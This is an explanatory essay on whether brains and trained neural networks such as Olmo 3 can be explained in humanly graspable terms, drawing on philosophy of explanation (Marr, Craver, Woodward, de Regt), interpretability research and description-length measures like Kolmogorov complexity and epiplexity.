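# Whether brains and trained neural networks can be explained in terms people understand

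## The question, and the terms needed to discuss it

A system is opaque if people can inspect its parts but nobody can explain its behaviour from them. Brains are a long-standing example, and artificial neural networks, the technology behind chatbots and image recognisers, are a recent one. The opacity of neural networks is in some ways stranger, since engineers build them and can look up every number inside. Neuroscientists, linguists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether anyone could explain either kind of system in terms people can understand.

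Olmo 3 is a good first case because it is fully open. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released it in November 2025 as a family of language models, programs that produce text, with 7 billion or 32 billion adjustable numbers (weights) each. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, which announced the release, the models come with the full training data, the code, the training logs and copies saved partway through training. Most models with downloadable weights come without the data, as Willison (2025) points out in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*. Suppose somebody downloads Olmo 3, asks it which of two decimals is larger and gets the wrong answer. They have every number that went into the mistake and can rerun the calculation step by step. But nobody can look through those billions of numbers and say why the model picked the wrong decimal.

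Ai2 does claim, in a passage that Willison quotes, that users can trace the model's behaviour back to the data and training decisions behind it. That would be useful, but it would explain where a habit came from, not how the model computes its answer when asked about two decimals. Researchers have made some progress on that as well. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) review cases in which parts of a model's computation have been traced, and judge that the methods are still far from explaining everything these models do.

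### What is inside a network

An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes some numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function $f$:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result $a$ is the neuron's activation. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −3, and $b = 0$, the sum is −2. If $f$ is a common function that turns negative numbers into zero, the activation is 0. A network has many layers of these neurons, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

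People write the learning recipe, which consists of the architecture, the objective, the learning rule and the choice of data, but they don't choose the weights by hand. Training typically starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one to reduce the error, which is how far the output falls from the desired one. The result is a trained network with fixed weights. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) emphasise how much smaller the recipe is than the trained network. The recipe for a network that recognises objects fits in under 100 lines of code, and they report that the students they teach it to come away understanding it. The trained network has millions of weights, and they write that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they understood how it tells a cat from a dog.

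A language model is a network of this kind that works on text. As Keller and Eisenmann describe it, the software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words or fragments of words ("unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness"), and converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. Layers called attention blocks then mix information from earlier tokens into each vector. The vector for "bat" might at first represent both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier. At the end, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training mostly consists of predicting the next token in enormous amounts of text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer.

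### Brains and grammars

A biological neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals from other cells through contacts called synapses. If the combined input is strong enough, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along its fibre to the cells downstream. Synapses differ in strength, and many change with experience, which is why they are compared to the weights in an artificial neural network.

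Neuroscientists use a few basic methods to study brains. They record the activity of cells while an animal sees or does something. They study lesions, which are areas of damaged or missing tissue, to find out what the animal can no longer do. They stimulate cells and observe the effect. They also map the brain's wiring. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them, but it does not by itself show what the cells are doing at any moment.

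All of these experiments are far easier on a network. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, made this comparison in 2023, noting that researchers can record every artificial neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input they like. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that people can also measure, replicate and manipulate a network's training history. It still describes the study of networks' internal mechanisms as "pre-paradigmatic", with plenty of intriguing results but little agreement on a framework. If missing data were the only obstacle to explaining brains, networks should have been easy to explain, because no data about them are missing.

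Neuroscientists had noticed this before language models became prominent. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) argues that even when researchers know an artificial network's full connectivity, dynamics, learning rule and entire history of training stimuli, what it would mean to understand the network is still an open question. According to the paper, understanding such a network probably would not directly reveal how biological networks, which are far more complex, operate, but it could give researchers a clearer idea of which experiments to run and what would count as success.

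Linguists start with a theory that people can read. A grammar, in their sense, is a theory of a language made up of a finite set of explicit rules, meant to generate the sentences that speakers accept, with their structure, and none that speakers reject. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys" and not with the nearer noun "cabinet", so a rule about neighbouring words fails and the grammar needs something like phrases. Linguists must then ask how the grammar relates to whatever goes on in a speaker's head. A language model already produces fluent sentences, but it doesn't come with a set of rules that people can read.

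This report compares three fields. Neuroscientists hope to explain how the activity of nerve cells produces perception, thought and action. Linguists hope to explain what people know when they know a language, and how children come to know it. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies the insides of models, and its researchers hope to explain how a trained network gets from input to output.

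### Opacity, secrecy and expertise

Philosophers were discussing a related difficulty before large language models existed. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know every epistemically relevant element of it at that time. The process is *essentially* opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible to know all of these elements. Which elements are relevant depends on the process and sometimes on the person. For example, one mathematician needs a step in a proof that another would skip as trivial. Humphreys had computer simulations in mind, which run through too many steps too quickly for any person or group to follow.

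The definition does not quite capture the problem in the Olmo 3 case. If a payroll program adds up ten million entries, no accountant could check every addition, so on a strict reading the process is essentially opaque to accountants. Yet any of them can explain what the program does and why its total is right. People lack a description of the language model that is coarser than the single multiplication. An illustration that Humphreys takes from the physicist Steven Weinberg comes closer to this problem. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and a reader would still have to work out where in it to find turbulence or temperature.

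Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds this definition of opacity too narrow, while San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. San Pedro's view seems right for networks, since researchers may be able to explain one behaviour fairly well and another hardly at all.

A model can also be unreadable to outsiders because a company keeps its weights and data secret, but that is a separate problem, which the company could fix by publishing them. Much about Olmo 3 remains unexplained even though its weights and data are public. Thomas Fel, who studied vision models at Harvard's Kempner Institute, says of a model's contents in Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet," and so he prefers the term "glass box" to the usual "black box."

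The expertise now available does not remove the difficulty either. Most people cannot read the code of a neural network, and a course would fix that, but Lillicrap and Kording already had this expertise and taught it. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, goes further, arguing that some of the opacity in machine learning does not arise from limits in people. In the usual accounts, opacity comes from a limit in the person, such as missing technical skill, bad practice or human nature.

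Brains are opaque in much the same way, even to their owners. Crooked Timber (2026), a group blog by academics, extends Humphreys's notion to the many brain processes whose input and output people can track without access to the steps between. According to the post, people long used the word "sympathy" for mechanisms, in the cosmos and in the mind, whose start and finish they could see but whose middle they could not. The word named these mechanisms without explaining them, and a label attached to a brain region or an artificial neuron may do the same.

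### Three levels of explanation

The vision neuroscientist David Marr supplied much of the vocabulary for describing a full explanation. In 1982 he argued that fully understanding an information-processing system means understanding it at three levels. His simplest example was a cash register.

The top level, called the computational level, describes what the device computes and why. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, splitting them into two piles leaves the total unchanged, and returning an item cancels its price. Only addition meets all these conditions. The next level down describes the algorithm and the way of writing numbers that it relies on. A register might use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry. The bottom level is the hardware,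 which could be gearwheels or transistors. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register.

The levels constrain each other only loosely, so a person can understand one completely without understanding the others. Someone who had the full wiring diagram of a cash register, but had been told nothing about shops or prices, would still have a lot of work to do to figure out what the machine is for. Marr placed Noam Chomsky's grammars at the top level because they specify the structure of a sentence but not how a listener's brain recovers it.

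Keller and Eisenmann apply the scheme to language models and run into a puzzle. All three levels already look familiar, yet nobody can predict from them what the models will be able to do. Engineers understand the chips. The software defines the procedure exactly, as a series of matrix multiplications, and the developers chose the objective themselves.

A plausible diagnosis is that people know the upper two levels at the wrong degree of detail. "Predict the next token" covers every question anyone could type, so it doesn't explain an error with decimals in particular. The matrix multiplications follow the same scheme whether the model is comparing decimals or translating Welsh, so they don't explain it either. An account of the wrong answer would need a degree of detail between these two. To give an invented example, one pattern of activations might represent the digits after the point,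 and a later step might compare the number of digits instead of their value. The explanatory gap that concerns interpretability researchers, and many neuroscientists, is the difference between knowing a system's parts and having an account of its behaviour that a person can grasp. For brains the gap is wider, because nobody has a complete description of the hardware and nobody wrote down the objective.

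### Levine's explanatory gap

Philosophers of mind already use the phrase "explanatory gap" for something else. Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, introduced it by comparing two identity statements, that heat is the motion of molecules and that pain is the firing of C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre). He argues that the first leaves out nothing crucial, because our notion of heat covers only what heat does, such as expanding mercury in thermometers and making some gases rise, and physics and chemistry show how moving molecules do these things. The second statement also helps explain what pain does, since a sharp object that pierces the skin excites nerve endings, which excite the C-fibres and lead to avoidance. But pain also feels a certain way, and nothing about C-fibres explains why their firing should feel like that, or like anything.

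Levine did not take this to refute materialism, the view that mental states are physical. His claim was about what people can explain and know, and he thought the identity might be true all the same. (His later work, according to Closer To Truth's *Levine’s Explanatory Gap*, has moved away from physicalism.)

The gap between the weights of Olmo 3 and its wrong answer concerns only what the system does, which Levine thought a mechanism could explain. Somebody could close this gap completely, for a network or for a brain, without answering Levine's question about experience.

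### Existence, discovery and grasp

The question "Can people explain a trained network, or a brain?" combines three questions, and the answer can be yes to one and no to another.

One question is whether a short and faithful explanation exists at all. An explanation's length, or description length, is the number of bits needed to write it down. Its faithfulness, or fidelity, is how closely the system it describes behaves like the real one. Faithfulness is always relative to a scope, the range of inputs and behaviours covered. The complete list of Olmo 3's weights is a perfectly faithful description but doesn't help anyone understand the model, while "it produces likely text" is short but doesn't predict which decimal the model will choose. Lillicrap and Kording contrast noughts and crosses, where three rules are enough to never lose, with Go, where nobody knows a compact set of rules for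 playing well. They suspect that broadly capable systems are more like Go, or worse.

A short explanation could exist but remain undiscovered, because there are too many candidates to search or because nobody has yet thought of the right concepts. Some of the search can be automated. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, used a language model to describe every artificial neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. Describing each neuron is still far from explaining how the model produces an answer.

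Last, a person has to be able to grasp the explanation once someone or some machine has found it. Lillicrap and Kording allow that humans may never understand such a network, though a more capable artificial mind could. Theories of explanation differ on how much a person must be able to do with an explanation to count as grasping it.

Humphreys's definition covers two of the three cases. His phrase "at time t" allows for an explanation that X hasn't discovered yet, and his clause about the nature of X covers one that X can't grasp. The definition omits the case where no short explanation exists, though Alvarado's idea of opacity without a deficient knower may be related. The three cases have very different practical consequences. If no short explanation exists, better microscopes and bigger connectomes won't produce one, and Lillicrap and Kording's advice to study how brains learn rather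 than their finished wiring looks sensible. If one exists but nobody has found it, giving up would be a mistake. If one exists but is too much for a person to grasp, a machine might still use it to predict or repair the system.

Evidence about whether people can find an explanation is easy to mistake for evidence about whether one exists. People have tried for a very long time to distil Go into instructional books, largely without success. That record bears directly on whether they can find an explanation, but it bears on whether one exists only to the extent that they were searching in the right places.

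## What makes an explanation one that a person can grasp

Suppose researchers find that Olmo 3 picks the wrong decimal because, as imagined earlier, a step inside the model compares how many digits follow the point instead of what they are worth. The model therefore answers that 7.125 is larger than 7.3. Most people would feel that they now understand the mistake, but that feeling is weak evidence that they do. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, quotes a warning from the philosopher Carl Craver that the pleasure of understanding "is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding".

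Thompson, a neuroscientist who works with neural networks, also distinguishes explanation from understanding. An explanation's quality depends on how it relates to the facts, while understanding is something a person or a research community achieves. An explanation sent by aliens could be true even if no human could follow it. Thompson adds that people explain phenomena, such as recognizing a face, rather than objects. "Explaining the brain" is shorthand for explaining all of the many things brains do.

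### Parts and what they do together

Craver is one of the "new mechanists", philosophers who think that explaining what a system does usually means describing the mechanism behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that most of them accept. A mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. A standard example from neuroscience is the spike. Channels in the cell's membrane open and close in a certain order, charged atoms flow through them, and the voltage across the membrane jumps, then falls back.

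A description of only a system's inputs and outputs doesn't count as an explanation of this kind, however accurate it is. Craver and his colleague David Kaplan call it a phenomenal model. Knowing that Olmo 3 gets decimals wrong when they differ in length would be useful, but it wouldn't tell us what causes the mistake. For a model to explain a system, Kaplan and Craver require its variables to correspond to components or activities of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables to match the causal relations between those components. A component doesn't have to be a single neuron or be located in one place.

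A plausible explanation can still fail to describe what happens inside a system. For example, a language model might wrongly say that 7.125 is larger than 7.3 because it reads decimals as version numbers, in which 7.125 comes after 7.3, or because it treats the number with more digits as larger. Mechanists call both explanations "how-possibly" accounts until someone shows which of them, if either, describes what the model actually does.

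Craver also proposed a test for whether something is a working part of a mechanism. It should lie inside the system, changing it should change the behaviour, and changing the behaviour should change it. Neuroscientists check the effect of a part on behaviour when they damage tissue and watch the animal, and the reverse effect when they give the animal a task and record its cells. Critics object that making a whole system do something already changes its parts, so the two changes aren't independent. Many philosophers therefore treat the test as a guide to evidence rather than a definition of a working part.

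To explain a brain or a network, a mechanist wants a set of parts, an account of what each one does, and evidence that these parts are really at work. Whether a particular reader can follow the explanation is a separate matter. The encyclopedia treats this largely as a general fact about communication, but it suggests that people find mechanisms easy to follow because one change leads to the next and each step is simpler or more familiar than the whole.

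### What would have happened otherwise

James Woodward starts from what an explanation allows people to work out. In Woodward (1997), *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, an explanation shows how the outcome would have changed if the conditions had been different. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, write this as

$$X_1 = x_1, \dots, X_n = x_n; \qquad Y = g(X_1, \dots, X_n); \qquad \text{therefore } Y = g(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

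Here $Y$ is the outcome, the $X$s are the things it depends on, and $g$ describes how. The relationship $g$ has to keep holding under at least some interventions that alter $Y$. An intervention is a change to the $X$s that affects $Y$ only by way of them. In their example, the height of a plant depends on water and fertiliser:

$$Y = a_1X_1 + a_2X_2 + U$$

where $U$ covers unknown influences. If $a_1$ is half a centimetre per litre, ten more litres should add about five centimetres. This is nothing like a law of nature, and it fails for a plant that somebody drowns, but it does explain a little. A theory of the plant's physiology would explain more because it would hold under a wider range of changes.

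What-if questions can also distinguish between the two explanations about decimals. Given 7.05 and 7.9, a model that counts digits will choose 7.05 as larger, while a model that reads decimals as version numbers will choose 7.9, because 5 comes before 9. Both explanations predict the same answer for pairs of unequal length without a zero straight after the point, so a researcher could collect thousands of confirming cases from such pairs and learn nothing about which explanation is true.

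Hitchcock and Woodward add two complications that matter for networks. First, the way a change is made can spoil the test. Water from a high-pressure hose may damage a plant, and the plant's height is then poor evidence of how water affects growth. A researcher who forces an artificial neuron to a value it never takes in normal use may be spoiling the test in a similar way. Second, a bad formula can be right at scattered points. They construct a version of Galileo's law of falling bodies that works for a few heights and fails for all those in between. They therefore require an explanation to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values. "Neighbourhood" has a clear meaning for heights, which lie on a line, but it is much less obvious which sentences are the neighbours of a given sentence.

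Woodward's account is more permissive than Craver's, since "it depends on the number of digits" can be explanatory before anyone has found the part that counts them. Nor is an explanation better on his account just because it is shorter. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that at least the early versions of Woodward's account allow high-level explanations to be genuine but appear unable to show that they are ever better than detailed physical ones.

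### Foreseeing what follows

According to a review of Henk de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, de Regt counts a theory as intelligible to the scientists who use it if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without an exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving particles can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster particles hit the walls harder. For de Regt, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and doesn't contradict itself.

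The digit-counting explanation lets a reader see at once that the model will be wrong when it compares 3.14159 with 3.2, and right by luck when it compares 3.25 with 3.1. A reader couldn't predict either result from the weights alone. Similarly, someone who knows what sodium channels do in a nerve cell can predict, without solving any equations, that a drug that holds them shut will stop the spikes.

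Whether people can grasp an explanation depends on their skill and training, so a mathematician may understand an explanation in terms of directions in a high-dimensional space even if a linguist can't. Intelligibility also changes over time. Thompson expects deep networks to become more intelligible as researchers develop better concepts and tools, and warns against inferring that later generations won't understand what an earlier one couldn't.

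De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, makes intelligibility the crucial condition and doesn't require the theory to be true, so idealised and even fictional models can give understanding. The reviewer worries that this lets in just-so stories, which can be intelligible, consistent and in line with the known facts. This is a real worry for neural networks. Somebody who sees that twenty pictures that excite an artificial neuron are all of dogs might name it the dog neuron. That explanation is very intelligible, but it could be wrong, because the neuron may also respond to pictures of other things, such as mops.

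### How much detail an explanation should keep

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for a neuron's electrical spike that included the opening and closing of membrane channels, but not the molecules responsible. Craver called their model a "mechanism sketch". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, critics took Craver to mean that more relevant detail always makes an explanation better. They replied that leaving detail out can improve an explanation, or at least not make it worse.

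Craver denies the charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he replies that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons for leaving things out. On whether more details are better, Craver and Kaplan (2020) hold a weaker principle, that *some* details about the mechanism are necessary. But they also define a complete description as one that includes all the relevant parts, activities and organisation, and nothing irrelevant. They call this "Salmon completeness", after the philosopher Wesley Salmon. A model that falls short of it may still explain and be adequate for its purpose.

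Which details are relevant depends on the question. The philosopher Michael Strevens considers a window broken by a rock. The exact path of each crack depends on a huge number of physical details, but almost all of them make no difference to whether the window breaks, so an explanation of why it broke should leave those out. Thompson describes a similar case in neuroscience, where cells with very different molecular make-up can share a pattern of response to input current known as Class I excitability. A single abstract model shows what these cells have in common, and adding one cell's ion channels to it would obscure that. Those channels would belong in an explanation of how that particular cell fires.

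Much of this dispute goes away once people agree on the question. They can still disagree about whether leaving out a *relevant* detail ever improves the explanation itself or only makes it more convenient.

Angela Potochnik goes further in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), defending assumptions that scientists know to be false. An abstraction leaves something out, whereas an idealisation adds something untrue, such as a frictionless surface or an infinitely large population. Potochnik considers idealisations a permanent and valuable part of science. People have limited minds and the world's causes are tangled, so a false assumption can help by removing enough of them to make one causal pattern visible. Hitchcock and Woodward, by contrast, argue that the van der Waals equation explains more than the ideal gas law because it continues to hold under a wider range of interventions.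 It does so because it drops the false assumptions that molecules have no size and do not attract each other.

It seems reasonable to side with Potochnik about what helps a learner and with Hitchcock and Woodward about what the ideal gas law leaves unexplained. With a trained network, unlike a gas, a researcher can test a simplification by building it into the system. For example, they can replace an artificial neuron with one that is simply on or off, run the network, and measure how much worse it performs.

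### Bonini's paradox and three thought experiments

In the early 1960s Charles Bonini built a computer simulation of a business firm, and his name has since become attached to a difficulty with all such models. As a model of a complicated system becomes more complete, it becomes harder to understand, until it is as hard to understand as the system itself. Thompson quotes an old joke to similar effect, that the best model of a cat is another cat, and preferably the same one. A complete model can still be very useful, because people can stop it, rerun it and remove pieces of it in ways they couldn't with a firm or a patient. But building it postpones the work of understanding. (The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta has argued that in neuroscience prediction and understanding can pull apart for related reasons.)

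A program could respond to every situation exactly as a certain person's brain would without anyone understanding it. Trained networks already have such simulators, since a second copy of Olmo 3 perfectly simulates the first. Mechanists would judge the brain simulator by how it works inside. If only its outputs match the brain's, it is what Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, calls a global model, which mechanists reject as an opaque black box. If it copies the brain cell by cell, it carries plenty of information about the mechanism, but nobody has yet separated the relevant parts from the rest. On Woodward's account, the cell-by-cell copy gives its users an excellent explanation, because its equations have the form $Y = g(X_1, \dots, X_n)$ and hold under a vast range of interventions, and the formula sets no limit on the length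 of $g$. On de Regt's account, the program's users understand nothing, since they can't foresee any result without running it. He offers his criterion as only one way for a theory to be intelligible, but it's hard to see what other way would help here. De Regt's verdict on the users seems right, even if the program contains everything a good explanation would need.

A correct explanation a million pages long, with every page clear, is a harder case. Reading it would take more than eleven years at two minutes a page and eight hours a day. (At a thousand weights to the page, the smaller Olmo 3 models would fill seven million pages, and no page would mean anything by itself.) Craver can count it as an explanation, perhaps even one that is complete in Salmon's sense, and so can Woodward if the pages state what depends on what. Lillicrap and Kording, as Thompson reads them, would not call it understanding,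 because they want something a person can take in, such as a textbook.

On de Regt's account, whether a person can grasp a million-page explanation depends on how the pages fit together. Strevens allows scientists to put part of a causal story in a black box and rely on what it does without explaining how. If the pages divide into chapters that interact only a little, a reader can treat most chapters this way, learn the outline as a short explanation, and look up the rest when necessary. Engineers work with large software systems this way. But if the effect of one page on the outcome depends on nearly every other page, no outline will be faithful, and even someone who had read and understood every page would be unable to say what the system will do next.

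An AI that correctly answered every what-if question about a brain would be much like the simulator, but with a better way to ask it questions. It would fit Woodward's account best, because he thinks explanatory information is for answering such questions. A doctor could ask which treatment would stop a patient's seizures and be right to act on the answer. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* gives a reason not to call this scientific understanding. It measures understanding roughly by the range and precision of a person's predictions about such situations, but adds that science also requires people to make their knowledge explicit and communicate it.

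The AI in this story gives answers without explaining why they hold. A mechanist would accept the answers as evidence about the mechanism if some of the questions concerned its parts, but the answers don't describe how those parts work together. On de Regt's account, the user doesn't understand the brain, because the user has to get every consequence from the AI. Asking more questions wouldn't make up for this. A system with just 40 parts that can each be on or off has over a trillion possible settings, and the user needs some idea of how it works to know which few are worth asking about. The AI itself has a good claim to understanding the brain on Woodward's account, but de Regt's criterion concerns what scientists can do with a theory, so it doesn't obviously apply to an AI.

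### What philosophers ask of interpretability research

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that humans can understand. This definition requires a mechanism, as Craver does, and intelligibility, as de Regt does, but it does not specify which humans must understand the result or how well.

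In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should be more explicit about such choices. They mainly criticize the assumption that a network has one true division into parts. When researchers split a network's activity into features, the properties of the input that it represents, the number of features depends on settings the researchers choose, and they often take this as a sign that the method is faulty. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one, and that interpretability researchers should judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. A division that helps engineers change a model's output might not help them detect deception.

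If there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts, two research groups could describe the same network differently and both be right. A division that predicts the network's behavior badly and fails when researchers intervene on the network is still bad for almost any purpose.

Williams and colleagues also object to the habit of ranking the study of a model's behaviour below the study of its internals. They recommend mapping how a model behaves in unusual cases and where it fails, because different algorithms behave differently there (comparing 7.05 with 7.9 would be a small example). They ask researchers to distinguish a representation inside a model, such as a pattern of activation, from what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Finding a pattern that correlates with true sentences isn't enough to show that a model has something like a belief. They cite the philosophers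 Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that the model must also use the pattern to produce behaviour that fits the belief.

### Four tests

The three accounts suggest four checks for any proposed explanation: how long its description is, how faithful it is to the system, how much it covers, and whether it still holds when someone intervenes on the system.

Description length is a proxy for how easily a person can grasp an explanation. "The model picks the decimal with more digits after the point" has 60 characters, or 480 bits at 8 bits each, while seven billion weights at 16 bits each take up 112 billion bits. (This comparison ignores what the reader already knows about English and decimals, which a formal definition has to account for.) The proxy is imperfect, because a compressed file is short but unreadable, and an orderly chapter can be easier to follow than a dense page. Short explanations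 also aren't especially likely to be true. Thompson quotes a comparison between a fixed preference for simplicity and a broken thermometer that always reads zero. Shortness therefore counts in an explanation's favour only if the explanation also does well on the other tests.

An explanation with high fidelity also has to reproduce the system's mistakes. If the digit-counting rule predicts the model's choice in 930 of 1,000 comparisons, its fidelity on that set is 93 per cent. A rule that always gave the correct answer would be a worse explanation of this model. The digit-counting rule might also have limited scope, holding for bare pairs of decimals but failing for prices or for questions in Welsh. As with Hitchcock and Woodward's broken watch, being right in scattered cases doesn't mean that the rule holds across a range.

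In the intervention test, a researcher changes the part the explanation names and checks whether the outcome changes as predicted. If the explanation is that a model ranks 7.125 above 7.3 because one step counts digits, then silencing that step should stop the model from ranking 7.125 higher, and feeding the step a false count should reverse the ranking. An explanation that only happens to match the model's answers can score well on fidelity but fail this test.

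These tests can conflict. Hitchcock and Woodward point out that a deeper theory of plant growth may cover many more influences but predict height less accurately than the simple formula for water and fertiliser. Anyone who claims that a network or a brain has, or lacks, an explanation people can grasp should therefore say how long an explanation they would accept, how much error they would tolerate, and which behaviour they want explained.

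## Whether a trained system can be described briefly

Lillicrap and Kording suspect that nobody will find a short explanation of a network trained on a hard task, because there may not be one. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. People understand the learning recipe, which they can write down in under 100 lines of code.
2. Training fills the weights with knowledge of the world, and much of the world consists of particulars that follow from no principle.
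3. Nobody can compress this knowledge to a size that a person could take in without making the network much worse at its task.
4. At least so far, people have only understood things that they could state compactly.
5. Researchers should therefore try to explain how networks and brains learn, and worry less about the finished wiring.

Lillicrap and Kording's example of a particular is what adults know about balloons, such as that they are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. Nobody is born knowing this, and people recognise around 30,000 categories of object. But Lillicrap and Kording do expect short models to work where the world is simple, as it is for the reflex that steadies a person's gaze when the head turns.

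They illustrate the compression step with noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and Go. The three rules that prevent a loss at noughts and crosses cover 255,168 games. For Go, they estimate 800 moves with 100 reasonable options each, which gives $100^{800} = 10^{1600}$ games. A fact that rules out half of these barely helps, since it would take more than 5,300 such halvings to leave a single game.

The number of possible games doesn't show that good play needs many rules, though. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 10,000, and whoever takes the last counter wins. This game can go in more than $10^{2600}$ ways, yet the second player can always win by following one rule, which is to leave a multiple of four counters. Lillicrap and Kording argue more convincingly that the rules of good Go play have a heavy tail, meaning that whichever few rules a player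 learns, learning the rest would still improve their play a lot. If the rules for telling cats from dogs also have a heavy tail, every short account of how to do it will be unfaithful. They can point to the disappointing instruction books as evidence for Go, but the heavy tail is a conjecture for trained networks.

### Bits, errors and scope

The standard measure of how short a description can get is Kolmogorov complexity. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define it as

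$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}$$

where $U$ is a fixed general-purpose computer and $|p|$ is the length in bits of a program $p$ that prints $x$ and stops. Switching to another programming language changes $K(x)$ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on $x$.

Kolmogorov complexity requires an exact copy, whereas an explanation may contain errors and cover only some inputs. One way to allow for this is to write

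$$L(\varepsilon, S) = \min\{|E| : E \text{ stays within } \varepsilon \text{ of the system on every input in } S\}$$

where $E$ is an explanation. A larger tolerance $\varepsilon$ can only make the shortest explanation shorter, and a wider scope $S$ can only make it longer.

Statisticians often put the cost of the errors into the same currency. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model $H$ of some data $x$ is the one that minimises

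$$L(H) - \log_2 P(x \mid H)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and the second is the number needed to write down the data with the model's help. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model is a rule saying a trained system picks the decimal with more digits. The rule takes 480 bits to write down and is right 93 per cent of the time. Recording the system's choices without any rule takes one bit per comparison. With the rule, only the exceptions need recording, which takes about 0.37 bits per comparison, so the rule shortens the total description after about 760 comparisons. A more detailed rule that took 1,000 bits and was right 99 per cent of the time would give a shorter total than the first rule after about 1,800 comparisons. How much detail the best explanation contains depends on how much behaviour it has to cover.

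### Short programs that take a long time to run

If engineers run the same training code on the same data, in the same order and with the same random seed (the number from which the software generates its random choices), they get the same weights $w$, provided the hardware does its arithmetic identically. It follows that

$$K(w) \le |\text{code}| + |\text{data}| + |\text{seed}| + c$$

where $c$ is a small constant. For a language model this bound isn't much use, because the training text runs to trillions of tokens and takes up more room than the weights.

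AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, can be described briefly. Finzi and colleagues point out that it used no human data and that the rules of the game and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, yet its weights take up megabytes and it plays at a superhuman level. A few pages of text therefore determine the weights completely. Perfect play has an even shorter description, "try every possible continuation to the end and pick the best", but no computer could finish carrying it out.

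Go is very compressible if we count only bits, which is a problem for Lillicrap and Kording's argument as they state it. Go seems to lack a description that is both short and usable in a reasonable time.

The physicist Charles Bennett supplied a measure of the missing part in 1988, which he called logical depth. In one common form, the depth of $x$ is

$$D_s(x) = \min\{T(p) : U(p) = x,\ |p| \le K(x) + s\}$$

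where $T(p)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes and $s$ allows programs slightly longer than the shortest. A random string is shallow because its shortest program simply prints it. A table of the positions of the moon and planets for the next century is deeper. It contains no more information than the equations of motion and a starting position, but it saves its owner the calculation. AlphaZero's weights are probably very deep, since the known short route to them takes thousands of hours on specialised chips. Someone who has read the recipe still has all of that work ahead of them before they can say why the program prefers one move to another. A good explanation would have done most of the work already.

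Finzi and colleagues build a time limit into the description itself. Among programs that run within $T$ steps, they choose the program $P^*$ that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]$$

where $P(X)$ is the probability that the program assigns to the data. They call the length of $P^*$ the *epiplexity* of the data, meaning the structure that an observer with that much computing time can extract, and count the other term as randomness. A human reader has a very small $T$, so Lillicrap and Kording's claim about compression should be about descriptions that are both short and quick to follow. That version is much more plausible for Go.

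A short recipe doesn't settle whether such a description exists. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and eight bits are enough to specify any of them, so all the recipes are equally short. The researchers trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. The models learned rule 15 almost at once, because its behaviour is periodic. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output remained effectively random to them. On rule 54 they improved slowly throughout training and extracted far more structure than from either of the other two.

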